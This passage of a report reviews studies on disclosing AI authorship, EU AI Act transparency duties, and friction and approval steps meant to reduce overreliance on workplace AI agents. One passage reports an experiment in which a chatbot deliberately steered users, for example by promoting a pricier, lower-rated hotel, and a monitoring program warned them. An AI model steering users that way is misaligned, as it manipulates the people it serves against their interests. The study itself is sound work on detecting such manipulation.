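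The penalty may be smaller for the sort of writing that colleagues usually post in a help channel. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan read texts such as an apology letter, a news report and a tutorial on new equipment, and rated the writer. They then read that AI had generated or edited a percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, and rated the writer again. Whatever the stated percentage, AI had written almost all of every text. Disclosure generally made the writer seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. Ratings fell most for social and personal writing, and people who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

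These participants had already formed an opinion of the author, so the experiment is more like learning afterward that someone used AI than like seeing a note at the top of a post. Asking people to rate the same author twice may also have encouraged them to change their ratings. Khadpe and colleagues found that a note about AI help didn't necessarily make readers think worse of the sender, which suggests that the penalty isn't universal.

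Besides fearing judgement, people may stay quiet about using AI because they don't think they need to disclose it. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026), 727 people considered hypothetical cases of AI-assisted writing as either a reader or a writer. Readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure was necessary. When the writer had let AI take the lead instead of steering it, readers were more likely to want disclosure, but writers were less likely to think they owed it. If colleagues feel the same way, people who paste in an answer they barely shaped will feel the least need to say that AI wrote it, even though readers most want those posts labelled.

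### Reasons to label answers anyway

Labels can be useful even if they never change how readers react. Suppose a company discovers that its agent has been quoting last year's parental leave policy for three weeks. If the agent's posts are labeled, someone can search for them, correct each one and tell the people who replied. Nobody could find them all if colleagues had pasted the same answers under their own names. Labels also let a company count how often the agent is wrong, which it needs to know to decide how much weight to give the agent's advice. The trials measured only what readers thought and did when they saw a label, so their results don't capture these benefits.

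A label also helps with accountability because it records which system produced an answer, but it doesn't move responsibility from the organisation to the reader. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also penalised lawyers who filed AI-generated documents with invented citations, treating the errors as the lawyers' failure to check. These cases concern customers and courts, and an employer's position towards its own staff may differ. Still, they make it risky for a company to assume that a disclaimer settles who is to blame.

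People may also have a right to know that AI wrote an answer, whether or not it changes what they do. Someone might want to know whether they are thanking a colleague or a program, or might object to discussing a health problem with a machine. In a Trusting News survey of more than 6,000 news readers, cited by Fang and colleagues, 93.8% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. Those respondents may care about openness more than most people do, but employees probably care about it too.

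Some organisations weaken their own labels. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company may post a disclaimer while promoting its AI tool as reliable or already vetted, which encourages people to assume the answers have been checked. Staff get conflicting messages when an employer introduces an agent as a trusted team member but puts "may make mistakes" in the footer, and the trials suggest that the footer is easy to discount.

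### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union now requires some of these labels. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, exempts cases where this is obvious, given the circumstances, to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It also exempts some systems used in law enforcement.

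The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Both duties are now in force. Breaking either can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

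The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. When the Commission approved the text on 20 July, its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

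One stated purpose of Article 50(1) is to help people avoid overreliance, but the trials give little reason to expect the required notice to do this. The notice need only tell people that they are dealing with AI, and a banner that did exactly that had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. The guidelines also mention preventing deception and protecting people's autonomy, and a plain notice can serve those aims without changing how people use an answer.

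Much of the guidance fits an agent in a shared channel. A provider can be a software company that sells the agent or an employer that builds one for its own staff. The rule can cover unprompted posts, because the person doesn't have to start the interaction. Agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting, much as Claude Tag does when it posts in another channel. Each person should get the notice by their first interaction, which matters in a channel where new members keep arriving. An easily missed notice doesn't count, nor does a vague word such as "assistant" on its own. An "APP" badge alone might therefore not be enough, because it identifies software but doesn't mention AI.

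Whether a workplace agent needs a notice depends on the exception for cases where it is obvious that people are using AI. The European Commission gives the example of an internal assistant for trained, AI-literate staff who know that they are using AI for tasks such as HR or IT support. But it also says that the exception doesn't cover helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may take for a human's, and that it should apply only when an average member of the audience would have "almost no doubt left".

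The exception for cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI may or may not cover a channel agent. The engineer who types @Claude knows that the reply comes from AI, but this may not be obvious to a new employee who opens the thread a week later, or to someone in a channel called "Budget" who reads a post from an agent with the same name. Because the provider has to consider everyone likely to interact with the agent, relying on the exception would be risky in a large channel with untrained staff. A clear label takes little effort and makes it unnecessary to rely on the exception.

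These rules mostly don't cover pasted answers. Article 50(1) applies to direct interaction with an AI, and the guidelines exclude cases where another person passes on the AI's output. If an agent posts through a colleague's account, the notice is still required unless that colleague properly reviewed the text and sent it, and having the chance to review it isn't enough.

Article 50(4) requires labels on some published AI-written text, but only when it informs the public on matters of public interest. According to *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the draft guidelines, private messages and internal documents aren't covered. Article 50(2) requires software-readable marks, but people reading a thread can't see them, and the rule exempts source code. An employer that wants staff to label the AI answers they paste into a channel will therefore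 generally have to make that rule itself, and find a way to keep colleagues who follow it from being trusted less.

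## Does making people stop and check reduce overreliance?

Friction is a deliberate step or delay that makes a person think or check, whereas a label leaves readers free to carry on as before. A company can require someone to approve a message before the agent posts it, or limit how often the agent posts unprompted. Before readers accept an answer, the software can ask for their own answer first, delay the advice or highlight the doubtful parts. A team can insist on a test or a second person's agreement before anyone acts.

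Nearly all the experiments are about readers deciding whether to accept advice. They are also relevant to approval, because someone approving an agent's draft makes the same decision. None of them took place in a real workplace channel.

### Answering first, waiting, or asking to see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the choices of 199 people who were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the questions it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing something else.

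Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to take an extra step, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. They either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image, or clicked a button to see the suggestion. The three steps had similar effects, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

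| Outcome | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forced step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly across all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forced steps reduced overreliance, but people regained slightly less than half of the accuracy they had lost to the wrong advice. Overall accuracy didn't improve, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Going by the averages, correct choices on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

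As with hedging, whether a forced step helps depends on how often the AI is right. With a gain of 19 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on right advice, these steps would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time (19/24). That threshold is very rough, since it would be about 90% if the true loss were 2 points and about 70% if it were 8. Even so, if an agent is right 95% of the time, requiring one of these steps for every answer would probably make its readers slightly less accurate.

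### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had everyone answer before seeing advice and tested what else might reduce overreliance. They analysed responses from 397 people, who each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice generated with GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong.

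One group saw the plain advice. A second group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A third saw coloured highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending.

The table covers logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last column applies the other two columns to an agent that is right in 90% of such disagreements.

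| Version of the advice | Adopted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Good decisions if the agent is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 64% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 70% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 53% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 63% | 59% |

Highlighting and implied answers clearly made people reject more wrong advice. People also rejected more right advice, although this could be due to chance. If it isn't, both methods would lead to worse decisions when the agent is fairly accurate, even though they reduce overreliance.

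The disclaimer did better than plain advice in both columns, which is surprising because general warnings did so little in the trials of labels. The result may be a fluke. It appeared only on the logic questions, with a p-value of 0.04, and Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this kind, so one could easily have passed the usual threshold by chance. But the disclaimer may also have worked because every participant already had their own answer to go back to, and someone asking a question in a channel often doesn't have one.

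With the jars, no version helped people separate good advice from bad. The implied answer left out the final calculation, so readers had to do it themselves to find out what the AI recommended. With this version, the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who resisted unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. The time people spent on the advice, relative to their first answer, nearly doubled. Some people probably decided the calculation wasn't worth doing.

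Participants rated all three altered versions as less helpful than plain advice. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate. A basic weakness of highlighting is that the colours show the probability the model assigned to each word, not whether the claim is true. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions in an explanation instead. That would direct readers to a more useful warning sign, but they haven't tested it.

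People also can't count on feeling unsure when they need to check. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had made the wrong decision about the advice than when they had made the right one.

### When is a check worth the effort?

People who don't check an AI's answer may be careless, or they may have decided that checking isn't worth it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of trusting the AI. If so, people will check more when checking becomes much easier than doing the task alone.

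They tested this in five experiments with a total of 731 people, who looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first experiment, the AI suggested an exit, and half the participants also saw the route to it highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route had no clear effect on overreliance. In the largest (50 by 50 squares), it made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall takes much less work than solving a maze of that size.

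The second experiment replaced the line with written directions ("left, left, up"), which are tedious to follow. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the line, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In another experiment, overreliance fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues paid more for correct answers, apparently because people check more when more money is at stake.

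This helps explain why written explanations increased agreement with wrong answers in Kim's experiment. Checking a paragraph about the population of South America takes about as much work as looking up the answer, and the paragraph makes the answer sound more convincing. The mazes were also unusually favourable to checking, because every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw, which wrong explanations in a workplace channel often lack.

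The earlier example of an agent that is right 90% of the time shows when checking pays. Its right answers save ten minutes of looking things up, and its wrong ones cost an hour. Suppose a check takes c minutes and catches every error, after which the reader looks up the right answer. Compared with looking everything up, the average saving per answer is

without a check: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 minutes

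with a check: 0.9 × 10 − c = 9 − c minutes

A two-minute check raises the saving from three minutes to seven, but an eight-minute check lowers it to one, so skipping it is sensible. Checking saves more time than not checking only if it takes less than six minutes. If a wrong answer wasted ten hours instead of one, following answers without checking would lose 51 minutes on average, and any check that took less than nine minutes would be the best option.

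A link to the exact sentence in a policy makes c smaller. A 30-second delay doesn't, and it costs every reader 30 seconds.

The calculation also changes when several people read the same answer. If ten colleagues are going to follow it, they will lose an average of 60 minutes between them to wrong answers, so an eight-minute check by one person is well worth it for the team. But that person spends all eight minutes and gets only a tenth of the benefit. A team that lets each reader decide whether to check will therefore probably check too little, even if every reader is being reasonable.

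### Does it matter what the step asks people to do?

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making people stop and check in tasks closer to office work. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

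In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the group that imagined a failed step accepted the most. They conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the difference in overreliance was statistically clear only between those two groups, not between either one and the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that adding either step is better than adding nothing.

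A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, people who looked for assumptions had 0.45 times the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. If the control group were right 60% of the time, the assumptions group would be right about 40% of the time. However, this analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results, and also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have accidentally coded accurate feedback as inaccurate. In that case the assumptions step helped quite a lot, but otherwise it may have done harm.

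Participants found imagining a failed step more helpful, but the group that did this accepted flawed drafts most often. A company that chose between safeguards by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the less effective one.

In another experiment, a forced step did no better than an optional one. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by promoting a hotel that cost more than a nearby alternative and had lower ratings. For some participants, a separate program monitored the chat, and a cartoon dog barked when the program detected manipulation.

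People who saw no warnings followed 71.7% of the steered suggestions, those who could dismiss the dog's warning followed 53.7%, and those who had to write a reply before continuing followed 63.0%. The researchers had predicted that the forced reply would work best, but only the dismissible warning clearly reduced the rate compared with no warning. The two kinds of warning didn't clearly differ from each other, so the results don't show that forcing a reply made the warning less effective. Explaining the chatbot's tricks beforehand had no clear effect.

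The dog's warning appeared beside a specific message that a program had flagged as suspicious, which may be why it had more effect than most of the general notices tested elsewhere. The percentages cover only bad suggestions, so they don't show whether warned participants also rejected good ones.

Forced steps can also fail completely. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forced steps failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, and they failed most clearly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, forced steps will help least with the people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking about it.

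### Annoyance, workarounds and habituation

People often dislike friction and look for ways around it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward ones, and with no AI. One awkward chatbot rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, another hid its reply every 15 seconds, and a third answered only with questions.

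All six awkward versions increased people's workload and the time they took, and also made the writing feel more their own. People took an average of 3.15 minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot. The 20-word minimum added 3.41 minutes, and the chatbot that only asked questions added 2.96. On average, every awkward version took longer than writing without AI. The cost argument implies that people with a choice would soon stop using such a tool or find a way around the friction.

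Some participants found workarounds. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A participant called having to reveal the same text again "a waste of time". People were more positive when the effort went into their own ideas, as with the chatbot that asked questions. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people relied less on wrong answers, so the results are better evidence of friction's drawbacks than of its benefits.

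Friction may also become less effective with repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people were less likely to disregard warnings that appeared at a convenient moment than those that appeared in the middle of a task. Bo and colleagues are also concerned that repetition could weaken their disclaimer, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely.

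The experiments on forced steps were too short to test whether people keep checking carefully once the step becomes routine. Bo's participants typically finished in under ten minutes, and Buçinca's took about 15. An employee might meet the same step several times a day for a year. If the agent is right 95% of the time, an employee who checks carefully will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and will have good reason to expect the same next time. A step that appears only for risky or doubtful answers would be less tiresome, and a larger share of the checks would find an error.

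### Approval before an agent posts

Friction applied before a message appears could protect everyone in the channel at once. The simplest kind limits when an agent posts. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI models choose when to post. They had 89 people chat in groups of two to four about research or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group and made 1,091 judgments about when, if at all, each message should have appeared.

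The researchers then replayed the conversations to 15 models one message at a time. The models posted too early in 46.4% of cases, before anyone in the group would have welcomed the information, and too late in only 1.0%. People who hadn't taken part in the conversations were too early in 39.7% of cases, so the task is hard for humans too. The models may have posted too early because they focused on whether the information was relevant. Relevance was the only reason they gave in about 93% of their written justifications for posting, and they almost never considered waiting.

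A short delay hardly helped. When the models could see five more messages before deciding, the share of posts at someone's ideal moment rose from 19.0% to 22.4%, compared with 57.8% when they saw the whole conversation. Turning off unprompted replies, as Claude Tag allows, would prevent early posts but also remove posts that people would have welcomed later. Only 44 of the participants' 1,091 judgments were that a message should never appear, although they had written the messages specifically to be useful.

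Wang and colleagues measured when people wanted information, not how much they relied on it, and didn't include deliberately wrong messages. Still, timing could affect reliance. Forming their own view was one of the steps Buçinca's experiment forced on people, and an agent that posts immediately gives colleagues no time to do that. If the agent waited an hour before answering a question, people might give more independent answers, but the agent's answer would come later. Nobody seems to have tested this.

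Companies can also require a person to approve each post. None of the experiments described here tested this directly, but many of the managers in the study by Wiles and colleagues missed most of the planted errors. People who approve dozens of mostly correct drafts a day may do worse, and some will approve drafts without reading them, much like the participant who typed repeated letters to reach 20 words.

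An approver who catches some errors may not reduce the number of wrong answers people follow if readers check less as a result. Suppose ten of an agent's 100 drafts are wrong, and readers would catch four of these on their own. An approver also catches four, leaving six. If readers stop checking because they see that someone approved the posts, they will follow all six wrong answers, as many as they would have without an approver. If the approver is hurried and catches only two, they will follow eight.

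It would help if approvers had to say what they checked, for example "I compared this with the current travel policy". Readers could then tell what remained unchecked, and approvers would have to lie to approve a draft without reading it. They might still copy the same sentence onto every post.

Posts that a colleague types or pastes directly never reach an approver. The chat service could instead ask people to think about accuracy before they post. Chen and Gero cite research in which such prompts improved the quality of the news people later shared, but sharing a headline is different from answering a colleague, who may be waiting for a reply.

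### Separate judgments before anyone acts

All these steps still require somebody to judge whether the AI's advice is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure that avoids this, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgment decides it.

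For a yes-or-no question, let h be each person's chance of being right and a the AI's. If all their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%, which is better than a person or the AI alone. The team would need a second person in 38% of cases.

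Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the chance that someone would be rearrested. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the decision. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. These results come from combining decisions that people had already made, so they don't show how well the procedure would work in a real team.

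The gain came from how the tree settled disagreements. The table shows estimates of how many decisions each method would get right in 100 typical cases, based on the rates Berger and colleagues report.

| Type of disagreement | Cases per 100 | Right when the person sees the advice and decides | Right when a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
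| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer. They adopted only 34% of correct advice that contradicted them, but rejected 80% of wrong advice. The second person in the tree, who had no first answer to defend, agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. The formula above would predict a higher rejection rate because it assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, but cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too.

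The hybrid confirmation tree therefore makes decisions more accurate by reducing under-reliance, even though it increases overreliance. It was about 10.4 points more accurate than a person with advice when the AI was right, and about 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The tree is more accurate overall as long as the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and the AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time.

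If following a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to about 92%. For a question like the one at Meta, where a mistake could expose user data, the tree could be a poor choice even with a good agent. A team could instead respond to disagreement by doing nothing until someone has run a test. This would block more right answers, but also more of the dangerous wrong ones.

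The procedure also depends on people knowing something about the question. Berger and colleagues compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who saw explanations as well as advice. Across 16 comparisons, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task that involved spotting fake hotel reviews. People working without help were right only 51.1% of the time on that task, so the second person's judgment was close to chance. The tree was most useful when the second person was one of the better performers, which suggests giving that role to senior staff.

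That makes it a bad fit for many questions in a channel, since people usually ask because they don't know the answer. It suits a decision that two engineers could each make for themselves, such as whether a setting is safe to change. The agent would have to hide its answer until the first engineer had replied, and the second engineer would have to judge the question without reading the thread. The first engineer wouldn't save any time, because they would do the same work as before.

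A conventional second sign-off is easier to arrange but loses this independence, because the second reviewer sees the first one's approval. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 40% of wrong answers. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 64%. If the second reviewer sees the approval, assumes the work is done and catches only 10% of the remaining errors, together they will catch 46%, six percentage points more than one reviewer alone.

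A test can avoid the problem of persuasive wording. If an agent suggests a command, an engineer can run it on a copy of the system and see what happens. This often takes less effort than working out the answer from scratch, so if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people should be fairly willing to do it. But tests can miss problems. A command that changes who can see a file may run without errors on a test server with no real users and still expose data on the live one.

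The software can also briefly block a risky action. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which interfaces that did this made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. A workplace could put the block on the command that widens access to data, where it would catch a mistake whether the advice came from an agent's own account, a pasted post or a colleague's memory.
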